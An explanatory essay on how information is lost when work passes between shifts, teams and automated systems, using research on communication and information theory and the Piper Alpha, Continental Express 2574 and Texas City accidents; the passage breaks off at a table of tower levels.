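# Information loss at handoffs between shifts, teams and automated systems

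## What a handoff passes on, and how it gets lost

A handoff passes unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from one person, team or machine to another. Nurses hand off their patients at the end of a shift, and control-room operators hand off a plant that runs overnight. A car with automated steering hands control back to the driver when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for. An AI agent, a language model that works towards a goal in many steps using tools such as a code editor or an email account, may stop partway through a job and leave the rest to another agent. In each case, a sender gives up the work and a receiver takes it on.

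The sender usually knows more about the work than the receiver will. After eight hours at a control panel, an operator knows a good deal that no instrument shows and has perhaps ten minutes to pass it on. Two kinds of text help. The record is the full set of logs, receipts, correspondence and readings that show what people and machines did and saw. A note is the sender's shortened account for the receiver. Most handoffs depend on a note, or on a short conversation that does the same job, because nobody has time to read the record and much of what matters was never recorded.

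### Four things to pass on

If a small charity's bookkeeper goes on leave halfway through paying the quarter's bills, her stand-in needs four things from her.

- **The state of the work.** The bookkeeper has paid every bill up to number 212, except number 187.
- **The reasons behind it.** Bill 187 comes from a roofing firm, which has charged for more tiles than the delivery slip shows.
- **The rules still in force.** The treasurer wants no money to go to the roofer until she has approved a corrected bill.
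- **Who is now responsible.** Somebody has to get the corrected bill out of the roofer, and from Monday that is the stand-in.

Distinguishing these is useful because they are found in different places. The stand-in can work out the state from the ledger alone. The bookkeeper may be the only person who knows the reason. The stand-in cannot infer the rule from the ledger, since an unpaid bill looks the same whether somebody forgot it or forbade payment. Responsibility depends on an agreement between two people, so the stand-in cannot establish it by reading.

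A stand-in who knows the reason for an instruction can also handle cases the instruction doesn't cover. If the roofer sends a second bill for the same tiles under a new number, a stand-in who knows about the delivery slip will hold that bill too, while one who knows only "do not pay 187" will pay it.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is omission. The bookkeeper forgets to mention bill 187, or thinks everyone in the office already knows about it. A note can leave out any of the four things and still include the others, and notes very often give the rule without the reason.

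Information is garbled when it arrives wrong. The bookkeeper types 178 for 187, or the stand-in mistakes a dispute about quantity for one about quality, or chases the wrong firm. Researchers find garbling harder to measure than omission. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, a study of how people pass information along a chain, the researchers wanted to count distortions, such as a "blue windmill" becoming a "blue castle", as well as surviving details. They dropped the distortion count because the transcript scorers agreed less than 60% of the time on what counted as one.

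A condition can also be passed on in the correct words but no longer be treated as binding. Suppose the bookkeeper writes that the treasurer "likes to look over" the roofer's bills. The stand-in knows the treasurer is interested but pays on Monday anyway. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "semantic availability", where the information is still there to read, from "operational preservation", where it still governs what the next party does. This failure affects rules most, but it can affect the other three too. The stand-in may treat "187 still open" as history, the delivery slip as a quibble, or the job of chasing the roofer as a suggestion.

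Finally, everything may arrive but nobody accepts it. The bookkeeper thinks the stand-in will chase the roofer, because she wrote it down. The stand-in thinks the bookkeeper has already written to the firm and that a reply is on its way. Responsibility is the obvious thing to be lost this way, but a rule can be lost too, when the office expects the treasurer to stop the payment and the treasurer expects the office to. When a note sits unread in a shared folder, all four things are lost this way at once.

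### Why the receiver seldom notices an omission

An omitted item is harder for the receiver to catch than a garbled one because nothing in the note looks wrong. If the bookkeeper writes nothing about the electrician, there may be nothing to report or she may have forgotten, and the receiver can't tell which from the note.

People are also poor at judging how much information they are missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 online participants an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with a neighbouring school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The other groups read the neutral fact and only the three arguments on one side. People with roughly half the information rated it just as adequate as people with all of it did, felt just as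 competent to decide, and were somewhat more confident (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Reading only one side moved the share who recommended merging by about 33 percentage points, up or down depending on the side.

This was a hypothetical dilemma for people new to the subject. An experienced receiver has some idea of what a full account looks like, and the layout of the note can reflect that knowledge. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reviews research on "omission neglect", which indicates that people judge by the information in front of them and that an explicit cue about missing information can correct the habit. A form with a line for "payments on hold" provides such a cue. If the bookkeeper leaves it blank, the stand-in can see that and call her.

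### Common ground and readback

The sender is also badly placed to catch the problem. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argued that what a speaker says joins the common ground only after the listener accepts it by giving evidence that she has understood. Until then, she may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, or may have caught the words without grasping what the speaker meant. The pair carry on until both believe that she has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

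Silence is weak evidence that a listener has understood, because someone who mishears without realising it gives no sign of trouble. In ordinary conversation, people also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as nods, an answer that fits the question, or steady attention.

Somebody who writes a note gets none of this. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties, and face-to-face talk has six of them. For example, the two people can see each other, and the listener hears the words as the speaker says them. Letters and email have the other two: the reader can go back over the text, and the writer can revise it before sending. Both are valuable, since speech fades. But the bookkeeper who writes "hold the roofer" on Friday evening can't see that the reader is puzzled on Monday morning.

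The person handing off work will probably think she has made herself clear. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back. One of each pair spoke an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by voice alone, ranging from ordinary interest to a suspicion of infidelity. Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Listeners believed they had chosen correctly 85% of the time, and speakers believed they had been understood 70% of the time. In 61% of cases both believed the listener had understood, and in about half of those cases both were wrong. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy for both speakers and listeners.

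Lau and colleagues chose phrases that are hard to get across, so the 44% is not an estimate of how often ordinary notes fail. They also didn't let the listeners reply, which limits what we can learn from the experiment about conversation but, as they point out, fits emails and notes quite well.

Speakers overestimate how well they are understood partly because they already know what they mean and find it hard to imagine not knowing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, found that overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically overrate the speaker's success, while the speakers did. Familiarity seems to make the problem worse. In *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers*, Carter, Epley and colleagues found that people overestimated their success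 more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Listeners have a similar weakness. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overrated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a distant Chinese dialect. None of these experiments tested colleagues handing over a job, but if the findings carry over to work, long-time colleagues have reason to be careful with each other.

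The standard remedy is readback, in which the receiver restates what the sender passed on and the sender corrects any errors. People do this unprompted when exact wording matters. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. In another call, a man gave his address as 49 Skipton Place, the clerk repeated "forty-one", and the man corrected him. Speakers also split long information into instalments and wait for the listener to repeat each one, which suits the limits of short-term memory.

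A simple acknowledgement achieves far less than reading the message back. Lau and colleagues describe a Mr Bassok who spelled out his surname to a travel agent, letter by letter. She said OK and sent him a ticket in the name of Bass, apparently because she heard the last two letters as "OK". If she had read the name back, he would have caught the mistake.

Readback has limits. Repeating a sentence such as "hold the roofer" word for word proves only that the receiver heard it. Restating it in other words ("so I pay him nothing, even on new bills, until she signs?") is much better evidence of understanding. Readback often misses omissions, because the receiver can restate only what arrived and the sender has to notice what is missing. It also takes up two people's time, and Clark and Brennan expect people to spend as little joint effort as possible. Hospitals have therefore written readback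 into formal handoff programmes.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a note can achieve. The quantity involved is mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. For two quantities with a finite number of possible values the definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values x and y. The fraction compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would if X and Y were unrelated. Unrelated quantities have mutual information of zero. If X is a yes-or-no fact with even odds and Y always matches it, I(X;Y) is one bit.

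Let X be the true position of the charity's accounts on Friday, Y the bookkeeper's note, and Z what the stand-in believes after reading it. If Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The stand-in cannot learn more about the accounts from the note than it contains, however cleverly he reads it. Xie gives a short proof in *Lecture 4* of a course on information theory. It adds up what Y and Z jointly reveal about X in two orders. Starting with the note gives I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), and starting with the stand-in's belief gives I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). These totals must be equal because they measure the same thing.

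The vertical bar means "given", so I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. Here Z adds nothing, so that term is zero. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, the inequality follows.

Shortening a record doesn't always lose useful information. Xie gives the example of a bent coin. Anyone estimating how often it lands heads needs only the number of tosses and the number of heads, not the order of the results. But someone who later wonders whether the coin got bent halfway through the tosses will need the order. Similarly, a handoff note may contain everything needed for the questions the sender had in mind but be useless for one that comes up later.

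The inequality no longer limits what the receiver can learn when he has another route to X. If the stand-in can open the bank statements, read the correspondence or count the tiles on the roof, his beliefs no longer depend on the accounts only through the note. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* uses the label "more data, more info" for the property that adding a second source never reduces the information available. With the record R as well as the note, he has I(X;Z,R), which is at least I(X;Z) and may well exceed I(X;Y). But he can recover only what the record holds, which doesn't include a remark the treasurer made in a corridor. He also needs a reason to look, and an omission from the note doesn't give him one. The inequality doesn't account for effort either, and a one-page note that he reads will usually help him more than records he never opens.

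### Chains of handoffs

Small losses add up when work changes hands repeatedly. Suppose each handoff keeps 90% of the items, and each item is equally likely to be lost, independently of the others. After five handoffs, the expected share remaining is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each handoff keeps 80%, the expected share falls to 33%. Keeping 90% after five handoffs would require each one to keep about 98%.

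Garbling also compounds, and it is harder to notice because the note still contains an answer. If each party reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question one time in ten, the answer is right only 66% of the time after five handoffs, not much better than a coin toss. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a general bound for this kind of error: at an error rate of δ, each step preserves at most (1 − 2δ)² of the information. In this example that is 64% per step, so at most 0.11 bits of an original one-bit fact remain after five steps.

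Real losses are neither independent nor random, and averages hide this. If half the items are easy to pass on and always survive, while the other half survive each handoff 80% of the time, the first handoff still keeps 90% overall. After five handoffs, 66% of the items remain, more than the 59% that would remain if every item had an independent 90% chance each time. But only a third of the fragile half is left, and that half may well contain the reasons and the exceptions. Items can also be lost together. If the receiver never opens the note one time in ten, the average after five handoffs is again 59%, but each chain of handoffs has kept either everything or nothing. Losses also lead to further losses, since a rule without its reason is easier for the next person to dismiss.

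Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, began the study of such chains with the retelling experiments in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and reproduced it from memory, the next person worked from that reproduction, and so on. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, part of the documentation for Dallinger, a software package for running behavioural experiments, the stories took on features of the tellers' own culture as they were retold. Later theorists modelled this mathematically. Liu (2026) summarises their prediction in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*: when each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected.

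That prediction is awkward for the charity, because stand-ins expect bills to get paid, and an instruction not to pay one is the sort of item a long chain would lose. A sender who writes each new note from the record, instead of shortening the last note, breaks the chain at that point. Researchers have begun to measure how much this helps when AI agents write notes for one another.

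## Piper Alpha, 1988: two jobs on one pump and a change of shift

Occidental, an American oil company, ran the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. On the evening of 6 July 1988, the night shift tried to start a pump, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves that afternoon. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990. In a 2018 speech, he said the night shift didn't know about the valve because information was not passed on at the change of shift and the platform's permit-to-work procedure was deficient.

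A permit to work is a signed form that authorises a maintenance job and states what the operators have shut off for it. It is also a handoff, in which the operators give equipment to the maintenance crew and the crew later returns it in a known condition. On 6 July the day shift went off duty before a crew had returned the equipment it had been given.

### The platform and its two pumps

*"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) describes four modules in a row on the production deck, at the 84-foot level. Module A held the wellheads, B the equipment that separated oil from gas, C the gas compressors and D the control room. The living quarters were above D. Sylvester-Evans managed the Aberdeen office of Cremer & Warner, the engineering firm that investigated the disaster for the Crown, and wrote the paper shortly before Cullen reported.

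Gas processing on the platform produced condensate, a liquid mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. Two pumps at the 68-foot level, below Module C, forced it into the pipeline that carried Piper's oil ashore. One pump ran while the other was on standby. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, if both had stopped, Piper and the neighbouring platforms Tartan and Claymore would have had to shut down.

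Each pump had a relief valve that opened automatically if the pressure rose too high. The valves were upstairs in Module C, so a person standing beside a pump could not see whether its valve was in place.

Occidental normally stopped production for three to six weeks in summer to remove, test and recertify relief valves. Steve Rae, who survived the disaster, told a National Academies workshop that the company kept the platform running in 1988 because demand for oil and the income from it were too high to stop. Rae had not known that anyone was working on the relief valves.

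### 6 July, hour by hour

In the morning a crew took out a permit for maintenance on pump A. The drive coupling was vibrating badly, and the pump was due for its 24-month service. The Crown told the inquiry that operators had probably cut the pump's power and closed the valves on its pipes, but that nobody had put in spades, the solid plates that block a pipe more securely than a valve. The pump was therefore out of use but fairly easy to put back into service.

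Pump A's relief valve, PSV-504, was the last on the platform awaiting recertification. Since the pump was already shut down, fitters from the contractor Score took out a separate permit for the valve and removed it early in the afternoon. Normal practice was to close the open pipe with a blind flange, a solid metal disc bolted over the end.

The valve passed its test, but the fitters did not put it back that day. Sylvester-Evans says they ran out of time. Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, adds that they had no lifting equipment available to refit it. They suspended the job overnight.

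The day shift finished at 18:00, according to *Process Safety*, a retrospective article on the disaster. The valve permit came back to the control room at around the same time. According to Human Factors 101, the permit was marked "SUSP" (suspended) and ended up on a desk while the people who needed to know about it were talking to each other.

Pump B stopped at about 21:45, and nobody established why. One theory involves hydrates, ice-like solids that form when gas and water meet under pressure. The platform injected methanol to prevent them, but a leak had halved part of the supply between 16:00 and 20:00. Operators tried to restart pump B and failed. Condensate was still filling its collecting drum, so they reduced the load on two of the compressors to slow the flow.

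They also turned to pump A. A production supervisor came into the control room and signed off the permit for the pump maintenance, and the maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. Alarms then sounded from Module C, and one operator climbed up from the pump level to investigate. The explosion happened at about 22:00.

### Where the missing valve could have come to light

Published accounts disagree about who told whom. According to a one-page safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005), the maintenance crew told the shift supervisor not to use the pump, but this message never reached the next shift. *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), by the institute's process-safety centre, CCPS, says that nobody mentioned the valve work at the change of shift.

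Cullen's findings support the later version. AIChE's *Piper Alpha case history*, a longer summary condensed from his report, states that the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the valve. Loss Prevention Bulletin also reports that the control room knew about the pump repair but nothing about the valve. The 2005 bulletin is doubtful on another point as well. It states that the crew left the opening without a regular blind flange, but Cullen found that a flange was in place and was not leak-tight.

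The night shift had accurate information about pump A. They knew it was down for maintenance. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, they also knew that the maintenance had not started and that the original fault was not especially serious. Given those facts, it was reasonable to consider restarting the pump. They might have been more careful if they had heard nothing about it.

Neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about the valve, according to AIChE's case history. A blog post by moonmetrix, which seems to reproduce an engineering article on the disaster, describes operators who kept a log but often left maintenance out of it. The night shift therefore had no particular reason to find the missing entries odd. The handoff notes for the previous day recorded that the plant was running well.

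Before restarting the pump, the supervisors checked the paperwork and found a permit that accurately described one of the two jobs on it. The other job had its own permit, and neither permit referred to the other.

The two permits were also filed separately. The control room sorted live permits into pigeonholes by location, so the pump permit belonged in the slot for the 68-foot level and the valve permit in the slot for Module C. Once a job was suspended, its permit normally went to the safety office, where staff filed it under the contractor's name. A supervisor looking for every permit on pump A would have had to know that Score had been working on it, and then look under "Score" in the safety office.

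Someone could have gone up to Module C and looked, but nothing visible from beside the pump gave anyone a reason to. The operators were also in a hurry, because condensate was backing up and three platforms were at risk of shutting down.

In each case, a simple step would have passed on the missing information, such as a line in the log, the words "see also the permit for PSV-504" on the pump permit, or a tag on the pump's start button.

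### What the inquiry could not establish

Cullen reached his conclusion on the balance of probabilities. The Chemical Engineer reports that the most likely cause was a leak of about 30 kg of condensate through a blind flange that nobody had secured properly or tested for leaks. Sylvester-Evans had earlier estimated that as little as 45 kg may have exploded, also a small amount for a platform of that size.

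The physical evidence lay on the seabed, and the investigators judged it impractical to recover the equipment. Nobody who saw the gas cloud or the explosion in Module C survived. Loss Prevention Bulletin notes that no senior member of the platform's management survived either.

The state of the flange is the least certain part of the reconstruction. Terence Sutton, the Score fitter who worked on it, died that night. Counsel arguing that the fitters had failed to fit it properly conceded to the inquiry that there was no direct evidence, and asked it to infer this from where the condensate had escaped. Score's counsel replied that the truth might never be known, according to The Herald. The Crown left open the theoretical possibility that vapour had ignited inside the relief pipe and knocked loose a correctly fitted flange.

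How tightly the flange was bolted matters less to the question of handoffs than it did to Sutton's family. If the leak came from the place where PSV-504 had been, it came because somebody put pressure into a pump whose relief valve was missing, however tight the bolts were. The handoff could be ruled out as a cause only if the leak started somewhere else. The Crown considered one such explanation, in which hydrates blocked the pipework of pump B and that pump's own relief valve failed. It called this technically feasible but a complicated chain of events, and the survivors' evidence pointed against it.

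Occidental's successor later sued its contractors to recover £140 million in damages paid to survivors and relatives. Lord Caplan gave judgment more than nine years after the disaster and assigned blame differently. The Herald's *Hero and colleague take the rap for explosions which left 167 dead* reports that he found two dead men negligent: Sutton, for failing to fit the flange securely, and Robert Vernon, the lead production operator, for putting pressure into the pump. He held that Vernon should have known what was happening in the process he was running. Caplan had not seen Cullen's report, and he acknowledged that neither man could explain himself. CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals* describes the 2002 House of Lords appeal, which was about the contractors' indemnities.

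According to The Herald, Cullen had found that someone else, on the outgoing side of the handoff, should have assumed at the change of shift that the valve work was unfinished, and should have told the incoming shift. The two judges in effect disagreed about whether workers taking over are at fault for not knowing something that nobody told them.

Caplan's answer may be a fair way to decide who pays, but it is a poor guide to preventing the next accident, because "Vernon should have known" leaves the next operator with the same pigeonholes. The answer still has some merit, because Vernon could have asked what other jobs were open on pump A. A rule requiring every operator to ask that before a restart would probably have saved the platform.

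### How handoffs normally went

Cullen found that the failures of 6 July were typical of the platform. Occidental had no set procedure for shift handoffs, and hardly anyone monitored them. He wrote that the permit system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner". AIChE's case history describes the permit procedure as "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded".

Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that permits often lacked signatures or gas-test results, and that operations staff often did not inspect the site before suspending a permit at the end of a shift or closing it as finished. It also reports that craft supervisors often left permits on the control-room desk, although the procedure required them to return permits in person to the responsible operator.

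The account on moonmetrix offers a believable reason. Maintenance and operations staff were supposed to meet, inspect the job and sign the permit together, but both groups changed shift at the same time and were busy with their own handoffs. The lead production operators did not go over suspended permits with one another. If so, the most demanding exchange of information came when staff were least free to take part in it. Rae remembers something similar from the contractor's side. He would sometimes go to the control room for an operator's signature, find nobody there, and have a coffee until one came back.

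A lead safety operator did monitor the permits, and reported no problems. Management took this as reassurance and did not check independently.

Occidental had also had a clear warning from an earlier accident with much the same combination of permit and shift-change problems. Nine months before the disaster, a rigger died when the night shift improvised during a lifting job without an additional permit. The day shift had not given them enough information. The company treated the death as a lifting accident, and the board of inquiry's report did not cover the quality of the handoff between the maintenance supervisors. Managers took some actions afterwards, but Cullen found that these had no lasting effect on practice.

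### Thirty kilograms and 167 deaths

The handoff explains the first explosion on Piper Alpha but very little of what followed, which is a fair objection to telling the disaster as a story about a handoff. In Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, the Energy Secretary mourns 167 men, more than a leak of 30 kg would usually kill. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, and the other two victims were crew from a rescue boat. That leaves 61 survivors, though *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* says "some 62" escaped.

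The walls between the modules could resist fire for hours but were not built to withstand a blast. The explosion in Module C broke through on both sides. It wrecked the control room and cut the power on one side, and on the other, fragments broke oil and condensate pipes, starting a large oil fire within seconds. At 22:20 the heat burst the riser that carried gas from the Tartan platform up from the seabed. Two more gas risers failed over the next hour or so, and the main accommodation block fell into the sea.

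Sylvester-Evans gives the contents of the three gas lines as 450, 1,280 and 260 tonnes, together more than 60,000 times the mass of the initial leak. Piper had no seabed valves, which could have cut off the supply.

Managers had known about this danger. Consultants advised in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the pipelines would take hours to empty. Two internal reports, in 1987 and early 1988, warned of the danger to personnel and of structural failure within 10 to 15 minutes. Management rejected seabed valves and fireproofing of the structure as impractical. Managers received these warnings intact and in plain words but did not treat them as a reason to act.

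Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen criticised Occidental for keeping the fire pumps on manual control while divers were working. This protected the divers from the pumps' suction, but it meant that somebody had to reach the pumps to start them. Vernon put on breathing apparatus and went to try, but failed. He then headed for the control room to raise the alarm, and nobody saw him again. Starting the pumps might not have been enough, since some of the spray nozzles were blocked.

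Smoke blocked the way to the lifeboats. Many people went to the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and waited for helicopters that could not land. No one gave an order to abandon the platform, and the Cullen report found no systematic attempt to lead the men out. Most of the dead were in the accommodation block. Most survivors climbed down ropes or jumped, some from 174 feet.

The objection is right that decisions made months and years earlier determined how many people died. Almost any large fire on Piper Alpha could have reached the same pipelines, and better permits would not have removed that hazard. But on the inquiry's account, there would have been no fire that night if the night shift had known about the valve. Both kinds of failure, in the handoff and in earlier decisions, appear in other shift-change accidents, including the loss of an airliner in 1991 and a refinery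 explosion in 2005.

### What the UK regulator now asks for

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. The main legal change was a set of 1992 regulations that required each installation to have a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies the major hazards and shows how it controls them. In its evaluation of the new regime, HSE (1995) said the regulations carried out some of Cullen's principal recommendations. Later regulations have replaced them but still require a safety case.

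A minister told Parliament, in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, that Cullen's recommendation 34 had treated standardising the permit system across the industry as neither necessary nor practicable. Cullen also did not require operators to fit seabed valves at once, but they had to show in the safety case that they had dealt adequately with the hazard from their pipelines.

HSE's current guidance on permits is a booklet numbered HSG250. It is guidance, so an operator may follow another method that controls the risk as well. According to BTW Media, a news site that has compared it with the Piper Alpha findings, it addresses most of the gaps described above:

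- **Work that runs past the end of a shift.** The operator needs a procedure for passing on open permits, which Occidental did not have.
- **Cross-references.** Permits for jobs that affect each other should refer to each other. This is the entry that was missing from the pump A permit.
- **Display.** People who run the plant should be able to see which permits are in force, without searching a filing system in another office.
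- **Handback.** The crew formally returns the equipment to the operators at the end of the job, so that a signature left on a desk does not count as acceptance.
- **Training.** Everyone who issues, holds or signs a permit should know how the system works.

Nobody can say how many accidents the permit rules alone have prevented, because they were introduced along with safety cases, a new regulator and much closer attention to fire and evacuation. Cross-references also work only if whoever issues the second permit knows about the first and recognises that the two jobs are connected. On Piper Alpha, that meant recognising that a valve in Module C and a pump on the deck below were parts of the same machine.

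## Shift changes before an airliner crash in 1991 and a refinery explosion in 2005

Nobody on Piper Alpha logged the missing valve. Outgoing workers did make log entries before Continental Express Flight 2574 crashed in 1991 and before a tower overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, but neither entry helped the people who came on duty next.

### Flight 2574 and the screws on top of its tail

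Flight 2574 was flying from Laredo to Houston in a small propeller airliner on the morning of 11 September 1991. As it descended through 11,500 feet, the front edge of the left half of its tailplane tore off. The nose pitched down, the aircraft broke up in the air, and all 14 people on board died near Eagle Lake, Texas.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found the tail's missing front edge in a corral three-quarters of a mile from the main wreckage. About 47 screws should have held the edge's upper surface to the tail. Investigators found none of them, and the screw holes were undamaged. According to the NTSB's *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574, In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), airline staff had removed the screws the night before the crash to change a de-icing boot, a covering that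 sheds ice from the front edge.

Each half of the tailplane has its own boot, and the airline had scheduled both for replacement that night. To change one, mechanics remove the whole front edge by undoing about 47 screws on top and about 47 underneath.

One of the two supervisors on duty in the hangar that evening took charge of the aircraft and told a mechanic to remove both boots. The other was running a major inspection on a different aircraft. Two mechanics went up on a lift, about 20 feet above the floor, and began on the right side from below. An inspector who had finished his own work offered to help. He was the smallest of them, so he climbed on top of the tail and took out the upper screws, first on the right and then on the left. He put them in a bag and left it on the lift. The lower screws on the left stayed in and held the edge in place.

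At about 22:00, half an hour before the shift change, the incoming night supervisor saw the inspector lying on the left side of the tail. He asked whether work had started there, but he asked the supervisor running the other inspection, who looked up at the tail and said "No". The night supervisor was short of time, with another aircraft due in and one needed for a 07:00 departure, so he decided to change only the right boot and put the new left boot back in stock.

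### Who heard about the left side

The supervisor in charge of the aircraft had ordered work on both boots, so he was the obvious person to correct this. But he went home at about 23:00 without asking his mechanics for a report or speaking to any other supervisor.

One of his mechanics did try to hand off the job. He reported to the other evening supervisor, who told him to tell someone on the night shift. He told a night mechanic, who then learned that he was not assigned to the aircraft and passed the message to a colleague. The colleague did not remember receiving it. Accounts differ on whether the message mentioned the left-hand screws. The evening mechanic felt sure he had mentioned them to the supervisor but could not specifically recall doing so. The supervisor said he had heard nothing about the left side, and the first night mechanic wasn't sure whether he had.

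Another night mechanic was told to ask "the second shift supervisor" what the evening shift had done. There were two, nobody told him which one to ask, and he also went to the wrong one. When he asked whether anyone had worked on the left boot, the supervisor replied that there would probably be no time to change it that night. This was a reasonable statement about the plan, but the mechanic had asked whether any work had already been done.

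The inspectors' written turnover form also failed to pass on the information. The night inspector arrived early and read it at 22:05, before the evening inspector made his entry at 22:30 and went home. The NTSB report quotes the entry in three slightly different versions, including "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots" and "helped mechanic pull boots". None of them mentions screws or the left side, so even if the night inspector had read the entry, the plural "boots" would have been his only hint of work on the left side. The evening inspector told investigators that he wrote the entry to account for his time.

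The other route was the work card for each boot, on which mechanics noted unfinished work. The evening supervisor had started the job early to help the night shift, so both cards were in the night shift's package. With little of his shift left, he didn't think it important to give them to his mechanics. At the end of the night, the night supervisor turned over the card for the left boot, saw nothing on the back and sent the aircraft to the gate. The blank card looked normal because nobody writes on the card for a job that hasn't been started.

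### Why the tail looked untouched

The left front edge was still in position, and nobody could see its upper surface from the ground. The night shift had also pushed the aircraft outside to make room, where no light shone directly on it. The night inspector climbed up to help with the right side, a few feet from the empty holes, but did not notice them in the dark.

The bag of screws could have revealed the omission. The night mechanic who refitted the right side used screws he found on the lift, along with new ones from stock, and had about a dozen left over. This did not concern him because he had replaced many corroded or damaged screws. The bag had held screws from both sides, so he probably used some from the left side on the right.

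The pilots knew nothing about the work, and no rule required the airline to tell them about routine maintenance. They flew the aircraft to Laredo without incident, though one passenger later said that vibration had rattled the drink can on his tray. The aircraft flew no faster than 216 knots on that flight. On the way back it reached 260 knots, still below its limit of 272, and the downward load on the tail was higher than at any point on the outward flight. The outward flight had made the repair look sound because it had not put enough load on the tail to expose the problem.

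The NTSB concluded that the accident would most likely not have happened if any one of four people had handed off properly: either evening supervisor, the mechanic or the inspector. This is convincing because the night supervisor did not plan to work on the left side, so someone had to tell him that its upper screws were out, which would have taken one sentence.

Better handoffs would not have fixed the other safeguard, inspection. The evening inspector was supposed to check the mechanics' work, but he joined in, which left nobody to check it. The airline's manual also required a dedicated inspection of any work on "stabilizers", which include the tailplane. The airline maintained that changing a boot did not count, although the job cards had "Yes" circled in the box for a required inspection. The night inspector therefore signed for the right boot after a cursory walk around the tail. It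 is less certain that a full inspection would have saved the aircraft, because it would have covered the right side. But an inspector who went up with a good lamp would have had a fair chance of seeing a row of empty holes on the left.

### Texas City and the tower that seemed to be emptying

On 23 March 2005, BP's refinery in Texas City was restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. Operators overfilled a tower, flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded at 13:20. Fifteen contract workers in and around nearby trailers died, and 180 people were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the events in detail in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

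The tower was 170 feet tall and separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light part and a heavy part. The heavy part left from the bottom through a valve. A gauge measured the liquid level, but only across a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. If the liquid rose above that span, operators had no ready way to know how much was in the tower.

The lead operator on the night shift began filling it at 02:15 from a small control room near the unit. A high-level alarm sounded at 03:09. A separate alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. He stopped when the gauge read 99%. The written procedure called for 50%, but operators usually went well above that, because the level tended to drop later in a start-up and losing it could damage the furnace. The liquid was actually 13 feet deep, about four feet above the top of the gauge's range.

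He then shut off the pumps and left the rest of the start-up to the day shift. Splitting a start-up this way was unusual, and the procedure covered only an uninterrupted one. He had not used the procedure or marked off the steps he had completed.

He left the refinery shortly before 05:00, about an hour before his shift ended, after briefly describing his work to his supervisor and to the night board operator, who ran the central control room. The log there had this entry: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM is the name of the unit, "raff" is raffinate, and "pack" means to fill equipment. When the day board operator took over shortly after 06:00, he could talk only to the night board operator, who had not filled the tower and could add little. An experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

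The log entry was true, but it gave no quantity, level or next step. The day board operator understood it to mean that the night shift had put liquid only in the tower, but the lead operator had also filled the heat exchangers and pipework. The day operator expected the tower's level to fall as that equipment filled, which was a reason to keep the level high. Had he known the equipment was already full, he would have had less reason to expect a fall.

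### Conflicting instructions

The day shift's instructions were as unclear as the log. The shift director and a supervisor with no experience of the unit left a morning meeting understanding that the start-up could not go ahead because the storage tanks were believed to be full. Nobody told the operators this, and the other supervisor, who had experience of the unit, told them to start.

The operators then disagreed, without knowing it, about which product to keep out of the tanks. The board operator believed it was the heavy raffinate, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. The outside operators believed it was the light raffinate and changed the valves by hand to send it elsewhere. Nobody wrote the instruction in the log or on the procedure, where the operators might have noticed the disagreement.

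Raffinate began flowing into the tower again at 09:51, and virtually none flowed out for the next three hours. An instrument wrongly showed some leaving. The level gauge was worse, since it showed the tower slowly emptying as it filled. Investigators worked out the true levels afterwards:

| Time | Gauge reading | Level implied by the gauge | Actual level |
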